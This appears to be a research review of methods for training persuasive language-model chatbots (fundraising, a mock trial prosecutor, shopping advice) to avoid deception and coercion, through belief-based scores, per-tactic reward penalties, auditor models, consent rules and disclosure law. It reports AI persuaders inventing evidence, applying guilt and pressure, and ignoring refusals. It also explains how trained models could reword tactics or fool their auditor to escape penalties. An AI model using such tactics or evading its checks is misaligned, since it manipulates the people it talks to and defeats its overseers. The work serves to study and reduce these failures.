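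When one user in PEPDS asked to hear more about the charity, the original reply only described it. The rewriting model's "empathetic" version added a request for a donation before the description.

A conversation with Shi and colleagues' system shows how hard it can be to tell comfort from pressure. The user had just started working and felt bad about being unable to give. The system replied that many people feel they "are not good enough and are not worthy", then said even a small donation could help. The user gave 50 cents, rated the conversation 5 out of 5 on everything, and wrote that the system "made that connection with me and was so patient". The user may have been glad to give, but someone talked into giving money they needed might have written the same comment.

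Warmth may affect honesty too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. This is troubling because the paper's instructions for making replies warmer required every factual detail to stay the same. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is the cause. The damage might instead come from a persona that is warm in every situation, or from further training of any kind, so the paper compares warm models with models trained on the same data without the change in tone. It also warns against equating empathy with surface warmth, which the PEPDS classifiers come close to doing.

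The argument for empathy as a safeguard is much stronger if empathy changes what the system does. Accepting "I can't afford it" reduces donations, but the system can say "I understand" and ask again without losing any. A reward that includes both donations and an empathetic tone will therefore favor asking again kindly. I would count a tone term as a way to make persuasion more pleasant, and rely on other measures for protection.

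In the work on donations, Zeng and colleagues come closest to measuring regret by predicting changes of mind, but their listeners were simulated. An experiment with people could test both views of empathy. Researchers would randomly assign listeners to a warm or a plain version of the school-meals system, each with or without the false deadline, then reveal which claims were false and offer refunds. If warmth eases pressure, fewer people should want refunds from the warm versions. If it makes exploitation easier, the false deadline should increase donations more when the system is warm. If the deadline added 10 percentage points to the donation rate in the plain version and 20 in the warm one, about 800 people in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect the difference.

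## Penalizing deceptive and coercive tactics

Rewarding a kind tone does not penalize lying, and requiring a minimum level of honesty helps only if the developer can measure honesty. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure deception or manipulation and then train a persuader to avoid it. One group scores what the listener believes afterward, and the other counts manipulative tactics in the transcript.

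### Scoring the listener's beliefs

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four tasks. A seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide books, hats and balls between them. In the first three tasks, the persuader is told whether each of five statements, such as "the house has a garage", is true.

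The researchers compared five measures of deception. Three of them ask a language model to judge the persuader's messages one at a time. A fourth, *deceptive regret*, adds up how far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction. Their own measure, *belief misalignment*, counts only whether the listener ends up further from the truth:

belief misalignment = (errors at the end − errors at the start) / number of messages.

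A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation. The score is the change in the number of false beliefs divided by the number of messages. In one example, a buyer wrongly believes that a house has a garage and a basement, and an honest seller corrects both errors. Over three messages, the score is (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67. A seller who leaves the buyer with more false beliefs than before gets a positive score.

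This catches some deception that a fact-checker would miss. In another example, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end the customer wrongly believes that the laptop has a touchscreen, is light and has a long battery life, although the agent never made a clearly false claim.

Omissions are harder to detect. Abdulhai and colleagues say their measure handles the case of the charity worker who never mentions the charity's thin record well, giving it a score of 0.25. But the donor believed from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, so the worker's silence added no error. According to the paper's belief estimates, the score comes from two new false beliefs: that the charity has high administrative costs and that its next project is not a community kitchen. The worker had talked about the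 kitchen throughout, so these look like mistakes by the model that estimated the donor's beliefs.

Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with deceptive regret and 0.58 to 0.67 with the other three measures. With so few conversations, the difference between the first two correlations could easily be due to chance.

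In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct unexpectedly had a higher misalignment score when the researchers told it to be honest (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they told it to lie to the buyer (0.47). They suggest that safety training made the model resist the instruction to lie, and that the instruction to be honest led it to add too many caveats. Alternatively, the measure may be unreliable for this model, and a developer would want to read a few dozen of those conversations before using the score as a reward.

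### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task. They tried rewarding task success alone, low misalignment alone, and both together.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for task success (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
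| Rewarded for both (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's main result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11, "without significant sacrifice to task performance". But the task reward fell by about a quarter, to 0.40, which seems significant. The deception penalty may not have caused this drop, because the seller that KTO trained purely for task success also ended at 0.40. Something about the training itself probably made the sellers worse at their task.

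The 77.6% figure comes from a seller whose reward had no term for persuasion, which limits what the experiment shows about persuaders. None of the sellers became more successful through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deception penalty still works while a system is learning to persuade. Imitation looks like the best trade-off in the table, since it halved misalignment with almost no downside.

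The percentage also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Raw scores in the house task mostly ran from −1 to 0.5 before the researchers converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. If the conversion was linear, a buyer whose beliefs became no more or less accurate would score about 0.67. The standard model's score of 0.49 would then mean that its buyers already ended up better informed than they started. Training would have increased that improvement, which is a good result but not the same as telling 78% fewer lies.

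Abdulhai and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained sellers' conversations. The models they studied are also fairly old, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that newer ones still mislead, at least in bargaining.

### A list of rules and some good examples

Wei and colleagues tested remedies on persuaders as they learned, using the Old Bailey game with the stubborn juror. The mildest remedy was a longer prompt that defined every tactic and strictly forbade the misaligned ones.

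They also tried training the prosecutor to imitate *clean demonstrations* before any reinforcement learning. They set aside 200 of the 1,121 training cases, had a model argue them, and kept only the 614 conversations in which the auditor found no misaligned tactic. In one version the prosecutor's own starting model wrote the conversations, and in another GPT-5.4-mini did.

The table shows how much each remedy reduced the number of different misaligned tactics per conversation before the researchers began rewarding changes in the juror's belief.

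| Remedy | 4-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| List of rules | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| List and its own clean conversations | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's clean conversations | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Most of this wore off during 100 steps of outcome-only training. The models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than models with no remedy at the same stage, but they also went back to misaligned tactics.

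This is what one would expect, because neither remedy changes what the reward pays for.

In one conversation, the prosecutor had the full list of rules and was trying to convict Samuel Harvey of assaulting an attorney. In its private reasoning, it listed things it would avoid, including "No false claims or misrepresentation." It then presented a letter from the attorney's secretary, dated two days before the assault, as proof that Harvey had threatened violence. The evidence contained no such letter. Even the invented text contains a warning to Harvey but no threat from him.

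### Charging 0.3 per tactic

The stronger remedy changes the reward. After each conversation, the auditor gives every misaligned tactic a 1 if the prosecutor used it and a 0 if not. The score is then

rise in the juror's belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics.

The examples below leave out the format bonus because it is about the same for any well-formed conversation. They use the smaller model's average results before and after outcome-only training, 0.49 and 0.86, but the tactics in them are invented.

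| Conversation | Rise in belief | Kinds of misaligned tactic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Fabrication, misrepresentation and belief coercion | 0.86 | 3 | −0.04 |
| One fabricated confession | 0.86 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Six fabricated facts | 0.86 | 1 | 0.56 |

With the penalty, a prosecutor that uses three kinds of misaligned tactic loses easily. But the penalty is one term in a weighted sum, so a single tactic still raises the prosecutor's score if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief. Here the fabricated confession adds 0.37, and the dishonest prosecutor scores 0.56 to the honest one's 0.49.

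Raising the penalty above 0.9 would make every detected tactic a loss, because the stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and no tactic can add more than 0.9. However, an honest conversation that the auditor wrongly flagged would also lose more than it could gain, and the prosecutor might learn to avoid anything that resembles a forbidden tactic, such as quoting a real confession.

The penalty needed to deter a tactic depends on how well the tactic works. Suppose the school-meals system earns a reward of 1 for each dollar donated, and each donor gives one dollar. If a false deadline raises the donation rate from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.1 to the expected reward, so a penalty of 0.3 is more than enough to deter it. The same penalty is too small if a guilt trip raises a few people's chance of giving from 50% to 90%, since 0.9 − 0.3 is still more than 0.5. A fixed penalty can therefore remove a tactic from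 most conversations but leave it in use on the people most susceptible to it.

### What the penalty achieved

Wei and colleagues trained with the penalty for 200 steps, always with the list of rules in the prompt.

| Start of training | Model | Change in misaligned tactics | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 4 billion weights | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| No demonstrations | 8 billion weights | −55.3% | +26.0% |
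| GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | 4 billion weights | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | 8 billion weights | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Outcome-only training had raised the persuasive effect by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so the penalty removed more than half of those gains. Some of that loss is intended, because part of the gains came with invented witnesses and confessions.

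Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini became much more useful once the reward also penalized misaligned tactics. The models that started with these demonstrations used fewer such tactics and persuaded better, presumably because they had already learned some effective honest arguments. The prosecutors gained little lasting advantage from imitating their own clean conversations. With GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty, both small models reached a balance between persuasion and misaligned tactics similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

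The penalty also reduced misaligned tactics in the house and nutrition tasks, which the models had not trained on. The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model.

In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the earlier prosecutor had invented a written confession and a surveillance video. With the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, the prosecutor argued from the real evidence. It stressed that both men had denied seeing the bag and that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a room that Gutteridge unlocked. The juror moved from 10% to 35% after one message and to 82% after two.

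The improved prosecutor was still selective. Neither of those messages mentions the testimony of Ackerman's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself and did not know how it got into the back one. Her testimony complicates the case against Gutteridge, but the list of 42 tactics has no entry for leaving out an inconvenient fact, so the prosecutor is not penalized for the omission. Measuring belief misalignment might catch it if the omission gave the juror false beliefs that it had not held before.

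### Repeated fabrications and unlisted tactics

The auditor counts how many facts the prosecutor invented, but the penalty depends only on whether there was at least one. The prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one fact or six, so cutting six fabrications to one doesn't reduce the penalty.

GRPO makes this worse because it compares attempts at the same case. If every attempt in a group contains a fabrication, each loses the same 0.3, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty. Training then favors whichever attempt persuaded the juror most, even if it contained the most fabrications.

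Wei and colleagues found that the penalty removed coercive tactics more successfully than distortive ones. The way the penalty counts fabrications may be part of the reason, though they did not test this. Another plausible reason is that a prosecutor can stop dictating a probability by dropping one sentence, but to avoid fabrication it must keep track of what is in the evidence. The prosecutors were often bad at that even when they had nothing to gain by lying.

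A simple test would be to penalize every fabricated claim, which the auditor already lists. At 0.1 per claim, six fabricated claims would incur a penalty of 0.6, and removing any one of them would reduce it by 0.1. The reported reductions of 55% to 72% also count kinds of tactic, so if a prosecutor stopped making threats but doubled its fabricated claims, they would not show the increase.

The penalty also doesn't cover tactics the researchers classed as acceptable, including guilt, compliments, scarcity and time pressure. Training a fundraising system with it could therefore lead the system to replace lies with guilt trips. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered a booking chatbot's lies out of its training data, the chatbot began talking people out of booking. Wei and colleagues do not report whether their penalty increased the use of guilt or flattery, though their auditor checks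 for all 42 tactics and could count both.

### Teaching the model to spot its own inventions

If some fabrications are honest mistakes, a model that recognizes them better should make fewer. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a second task to outcome-only training. The model read a conversation up to a certain point, then a claim, and had to say whether the claim was true. The added loss was

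−log(probability the model gives to the correct answer),

and they scaled it so that its pull on the weights was a quarter as strong as that of the persuasion reward.

The examples came in four kinds, with 481 of each.

| Claim | Correct answer | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication from an earlier conversation | False | About 10 words |
| Real item of evidence | True | About 33 words |
| Real item with one detail changed | False | About 35 words |
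| Real item in different words | True | About 35 words |

The models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned tactics per conversation as models given outcome-only training without this task. Models trained with the penalty behaved better without becoming noticeably better at spotting fabrications. Wei and colleagues conclude that learning to recognize fabrications does not by itself teach a model to avoid making them.

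That is probably right, since an invented confession still earns the full reward. But the test may exaggerate what the models had learned. The researchers added the altered evidence so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. This supplied long false claims, but all the short claims in training were still false, and the test that produced the near-perfect scores consisted of short fabrications taken from conversations. A model could pass it by answering "false" to anything of about ten words. Adding short true claims such as "Gutteridge was sober" would show whether the models were relying on length.

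Even if the model can detect fabrications, that ability might be more useful outside the training loss. The developer could ask the model to check each draft before sending it, as PersuaBot does, or subtract points for claims the model identifies as false. This experiment did not include either method.

### One model as juror, auditor and examiner

The same model plays the juror, flags tactics for the penalty, and counts how many remain after training. The reductions of 55% to 72% are therefore reductions in the tactics this model flags. A prosecutor can lower the count by dropping a tactic or by rewording it so that the model doesn't flag it, and both earn the same reward.

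Suppose the auditor flags three tactics per conversation before training and one afterwards, a fall of 67%. If the prosecutor has also learned to disguise one tactic per conversation that the auditor would previously have caught, the real fall is from three to two, or 33%.

If the auditor catches a tactic only half the time, the average penalty also falls, to 0.15, and training still favors the tactic whenever it adds more than that to the reward.

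The auditor is instructed not to count statements that something is absent, so prosecutors might be able to disguise deception as such statements. For example, the claim "nobody in the house heard an argument" could mislead the juror as much as an invented witness could, without being counted. It is unknown whether the trained prosecutors moved toward such claims.

In the human audit of 30 conversations, people agreed with 95% of the auditor's 330 verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). This gives limited reassurance, because almost all the disagreements were about the six most common tactics. People agreed with 91% of the 180 verdicts on those tactics and disagreed with about 16.

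The reviewers, doctoral students in language processing, saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own. This makes agreement more likely, especially when a tactic is subtle and the auditor has marked it absent. Some of the conversations came from models trained with the penalty for 100 steps, but none came from the models at step 200, which produced the main results and had twice as long to learn tactics that the auditor misses. The paper also doesn't separate missed tactics from false alarms, and only missed tactics would make the penalty look more effective than it was.

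No independent model has checked the auditor either. Wei and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash only as a second juror, which doesn't show whether the prosecutors had learned to evade the auditor.

Research on other tasks gives some reason to worry that models could learn to fool the Old Bailey auditor. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on scores from small judges with 1.7 billion weights. The models' scores from those judges became very high, but their scores from a much stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, eventually fell. The decline was less severe when the small judge reasoned before scoring. The Old Bailey auditor is about 20 times larger than those small judges and looks for specific tactics, so it should be harder to fool.

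Replacing the judge with one from another company may not be enough. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own approval of its answers as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose from about 65% to more than 80%, but it still got only about a quarter right. A Qwen model judging answers from two of those runs accepted about 35% of the wrong ones before Gemma's training and more than 60% afterwards.

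The judge did much better there when it solved each problem itself without seeing the proposed answer, accepting only about 0.5% of wrong answers. The closest equivalent in persuasion is to compare every claim with a fixed list of facts. This works for detecting fabrication but not coercion, because a list of facts can't settle whether "I urge you to update your belief" is undue pressure.

For coercion, the best available check is to have people label conversations from the fully trained model without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The sample can be small. If people found no misaligned tactics in 100 conversations that the auditor had passed, then probably fewer than 3% of all the conversations it passes contain one.

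## Consent, disclosure and the right to refuse

An auditor can find a threat or an invented deadline in a transcript, but will have much more trouble telling whether the listener wanted to be persuaded, felt free to say no, or was glad afterward to have donated.

### Three kinds of consent

When the woman in the school-meals example opens the chat, she agrees to talk but not necessarily to be persuaded, because she may expect a survey or a help desk. *Consent to be persuaded* means she knows the system is trying to get a donation and continues anyway. *Endorsement* comes later, when she knows which claims were true and still thinks she was right to give.

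Whether people agree to hear a pitch is separate from whether they are later glad they gave. Most of the experiments with people secured only their agreement to talk. PersuasionForGood listeners knew they would talk about a charity but not that their partner was assigned to get a donation, and in the petition experiments, researchers told the models to hide their aim.

Wang and colleagues wanted people who talk to any system in real use to know that it is a program, to be able to reach the human team behind it, and to give active consent before anyone analyzes their psychological traits. The fundraising policy that Zeng and colleagues trained would need that consent, because it estimates the listener's personality after each exchange. Their paper stresses consent as a principle but does not describe the system ever asking for it.

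### Asking first

The most detailed rules on permission come from *motivational interviewing*, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) defines "persuade with permission". Persuasion counts as permitted if the counselor asks for permission directly or words the advice so that the client is free to ignore it. Permission can come during the persuasion or shortly before or after it. The counselor doesn't need permission to give neutral information.

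Under this rule, the school-meals system could tell anyone who asks that a dollar buys four meals, but it would need permission before arguing that they should give a dollar.

The definition works for counselors who sincerely ask permission, but it would make a poor reward term. *GPTCoach* (2024), which describes an exercise-coaching chatbot, uses a similar rule and accepts "This may or may not make sense to you" as an indirect request for permission. A system trained to increase donations could attach that sentence to every request and keep pressing. A stricter term would count only an explicit yes from the listener.

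Instructing models to ask permission before giving advice has had mixed results. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) prompts GPT-4 to seek consent before giving advice or raising a concern. GPTCoach mostly followed motivational interviewing but still gave some advice without permission.

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a prompted chatbot on 106 smokers. An automated assessment found that 98% of its messages followed motivational interviewing. A second model checks both sides' messages for signs that the conversation is ending. When it finds one, the chatbot sums up and asks whether the person wants to continue.

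A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone talked with the chatbot, and the researchers had mainly selected people with low confidence, so some of the rise may have happened anyway. The test also can't show how much asking permission contributed.

### Three requests, then stop

Zeng and colleagues limited donation requests to three, but only when generating training conversations. The trained policy selects the tactic with the highest estimated value, and the paper describes nothing that would prevent a fourth request.

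The limit may even make the policy less predictable. If the generated conversations never contain a fourth request, training provides little evidence about what one would achieve, and the policy's estimate of its value is largely a guess. The developer could fix this by removing requests from the available tactics after the third. Even then, three is a generous limit, because the two speakers share at most ten turns and the system could ask for money in more than half of its messages.

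A rule to stop after a refusal would protect people better, but the system has to recognize the refusal. If the listener didn't agree to donate, the chatbot that Shi and colleagues tested in 2020 continued until it ran out of appeals. People could leave only after ten turns or when the chatbot closed the conversation. One participant complained that it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly".

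Shi and colleagues think errors in classifying the listener's messages may explain some of this. Their classifier sorted messages into 14 types and was right 62% of the time, or 84% with hand-written rules added. They don't report its accuracy on refusals. If it recognized 84% of them, it would miss the first "no" from about one person in six. When the classification is uncertain, the system should probably ask whether the person would rather it stopped.

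A fixed rule would be safer here than a deduction for each later appeal, which a successful appeal could outweigh.

### Cooling off and regret

A cooling-off period lets people reverse a decision after the conversation. EU consumer law gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. A developer could apply the same idea in training by rewarding the system only for donations that the donor confirms the next day.

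A regret survey is a more direct way to ask, and the closest thing to one used in training comes from work on shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose among three products. Customers had to ask the chatbot about the products' features, which only it could see.

In ordinary training, a language model playing the customer rated the service as soon as it had made its choice. The new method delayed the rating until the model had learned whether the product met its requirement. The chatbot can raise an immediate rating by creating false hopes, but it can't change the product's actual features.

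The researchers then had 200 people role-play as customers of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Regret here means choosing to return the product. Participants made no real purchases and could only pick from a few fixed questions with prepared answers, but the gap in regret is large. Immediate satisfaction hardly differed, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation would have missed the problem.

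Donors are harder to survey about regret than buyers, because they receive no product to judge. Suppose an honest reply brings in $50 from 50 people, and two later want their money back, leaving $48. A reply that invents a sponsor's deadline brings in $60 from 60 people. If those donors learn that there was no sponsor, 15 want a refund, leaving $45. If nobody tells them, perhaps three want a refund, leaving $57, and the dishonest reply looks better. A regret survey therefore has to tell donors about any false claims before asking whether they want a refund, so someone has to check the claims first.

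The table lists how each rule could become a reward term and how far anyone has taken it.

| Rule | Possible reward term | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before soliciting | Credit for a gift only if the listener agreed to hear the pitch | Prompted counseling chatbots, tested with people |
| Cap on requests | Deduction for each request after the third | Used only to generate training conversations |
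| Stop after a refusal | Deduction for each later appeal | A prompted counseling chatbot offers to stop; proposed for donations |
| Cooling-off period | Credit only for gifts confirmed the next day | Exists in consumer law; proposed for training |
| Regret survey | Deduction for gifts that donors want back | Trained with simulated shoppers, tested with people; proposed for donations |

### When keeping a promise is a bad sign

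Zeng and colleagues penalize the system when someone agrees to donate and then changes their mind. The penalty works as intended if the system gets agreement only from people who mean it. But the system could also avoid the penalty by making it embarrassing to back out, for example by saying, "Wonderful, I've told the team to expect your dollar!" It earns the full reward either way, because the listener agrees and pays.

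Shi and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to separate concern for a cause from social pressure. Among people who believed the identity shown on the screen, those who thought they were talking to a human had about twice the odds of giving a different amount from the one they had promised. The researchers suggest that people promise more to save face in front of another person. When the supposed human also asked personal questions, people were more likely to give what they had promised. They may have come to care about the cause, or they may have found it harder to let down a friendly stranger.

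To separate them, researchers could randomly vary how easy it is to withdraw. Half the listeners would confirm their gift in the chat, and the other half privately a day later, with "nothing" as the preselected amount. These numbers, per 100 listeners, are invented:

| | System that wins sincere agreement | System that makes withdrawal awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Agree during the conversation | 50 | 70 |
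| Give when they confirm in the chat | 48 | 67 |
| Give when they confirm privately a day later | 47 | 45 |

With either system, about 4% of those who agreed change their minds during the chat, so the penalty is nearly the same. The private confirmation reveals the problem with the second system, because 25 of its 70 promises are not confirmed. A test with about 80 people per group would usually detect a fall that large. Some sincere people would forget to confirm, so comparing the two systems is more informative than looking at either fall alone.

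PersuasionForGood partly does this already, because people entered their donations privately, though only moments after the conversation. The penalty would be riskier in a deployed system that takes payment inside the chat. The simulated listener in Zeng and colleagues' tests doesn't help here, because it has no money and can't be embarrassed.

### Saying that it is a bot

Shi and colleagues randomly labeled their fundraising chatbot either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The label appeared beside every message, but 36.1% of the people who saw "Jessie (bot)" still thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie".

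Donations depended more on whether people believed Jessie was human than on the identity they were shown. Those who thought Jessie was human had about 1.6 times the odds of donating. Among people who believed the displayed identity, Shi and colleagues found that the bot label reduced the odds of donating by about 40%, which would lower a 50% donation rate to about 37%.

That second result is weaker than it looks because, among people who saw "Jessie", the analysis keeps only the third who took it for a human. Those people may be more trusting or have had a smoother conversation, and either could make them more generous. Random assignment no longer rules out these explanations once people are selected by what they came to believe.

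Hiding that a chatbot is a machine may not help a charity much. The people least likely to give were those who saw only the name "Jessie" and suspected a bot. Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, found that giving a charity's chatbot a name and a personal story didn't make people more willing to donate and led to more negative attitudes toward it. The study had only 76 participants, and it varied how human the chatbot seemed, not whether it disclosed what it was.

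Newer experiments on opinions mostly find that an AI label has little effect on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave people written policy messages that moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labeling the author as AI or human made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Noels and colleagues, however, cite a study by Teigen and colleagues in which the label could make political arguments less persuasive.

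### Saying what the bot wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to talk with the same persuasive chatbot under one of three levels of disclosure. The first group saw no label. The second saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third was also told which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to change their opinion without revealing that aim.

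| Disclosure | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

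Disclosing the aim cut the change in half. The chatbot's effect may have fallen by more than that, because all three groups talked with a persuader and some of the change might have happened without one. If 2 points of the change would have happened anyway, the chatbot's effect fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%.

The fuller disclosure also made people argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative and favor harsher penalties for the campaign behind it. That gives a campaign a reason to disclose as little as the law allows. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure caused these reactions. Most people would be wary if they learned that a chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose. A charity that openly asks for money has no such instructions to disclose, so it might lose fewer donations than these figures suggest.

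In the e-book experiment, by contrast, labels and a warning only slightly reduced how often people chose sponsored books. The effect of disclosure depends on the setting, and nobody has yet tested it with a modern model asking for real donations.

Disclosure also counts as consent only if people can act on it. Everyone in this experiment had to complete two rounds of conversation to continue the paid survey. Only ten people in the full-disclosure group left at the card or just after it, compared with five in the group with the AI label. In real life, many more might close the window, and a fair test would let participants leave without losing anything.

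### What the law covers

No major law in the EU or the United States regulates persuasive chatbots as a category, but several cover parts of what they do. These laws treat the same lie differently depending on who tells it.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, distort their behavior, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Manipulation can be the system's objective or its effect, and the Act's preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm. This matters for trained systems because their developers may never have wanted them to lie.

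The false ten-minute deadline could meet the first three conditions, but losing a dollar is hardly significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation also applies only if significant harm is likely. It would not obviously cover a system that finds people prone to guilt.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on August 2, 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The article doesn't require them to disclose the chatbot's aim, so it mandates the kind of label that had no detectable effect in the experiment. Almost everyone there recognized the chatbot without a label, so a provider might even argue that it was exempt. EU rules on political advertising do require sponsors to identify themselves, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say those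 rules don't govern chatbots.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans trying to rush buyers by falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time. It also bans persistent and unwanted solicitation by email and other remote media. Neither ban requires proof of significant harm. Both apply to traders dealing with consumers, so a charity asking for a gift usually falls outside them.

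California's bot statute, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. Shi and colleagues cite the statute as a reason to study disclosure, but as enacted it doesn't cover the kind of bot they tested, because it applies neither to donations nor to opinions unconnected to an election.

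The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether a person or a program carries them out. Its powers under the FTC Act generally don't extend to genuine nonprofits, but they cover companies that raise money for them.

| Law | Charity bot | Political persuader | Sales bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely |
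| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU consumer law | Usually not | No | Yes |
| California's bot statute | No | Only to influence a vote in an election | Yes |
| FTC Act | Mainly for-profit fundraisers | Generally not | Yes |

Other laws on fraud, charities and elections may fill some of the gaps, particularly in individual countries and US states.

There appears to be no public case of an authority using any of these laws against a charity, political or sales chatbot for how it persuaded someone. Article 50 has applied for only two months, so a decision under it would be surprising.

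The nearest precedents involve older technology. In 2016 the FTC settled with the dating site Ashley Madison, which had used fake profiles of women to get men to pay for membership. In 2021 the FTC and state authorities settled with a telephone fundraising operation over more than a billion deceptive calls, most of them automated. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games, partly for misleading countdown timers in the game *Fortnite*.

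In all three cases, the authorities could point to practices that a company had chosen and repeated. A trained system might invent a deadline for one listener in fifty and word it differently each time. To detect this, a regulator would need the transcripts and the facts the system had, and none of the laws above generally requires a charity or a shop to keep both.
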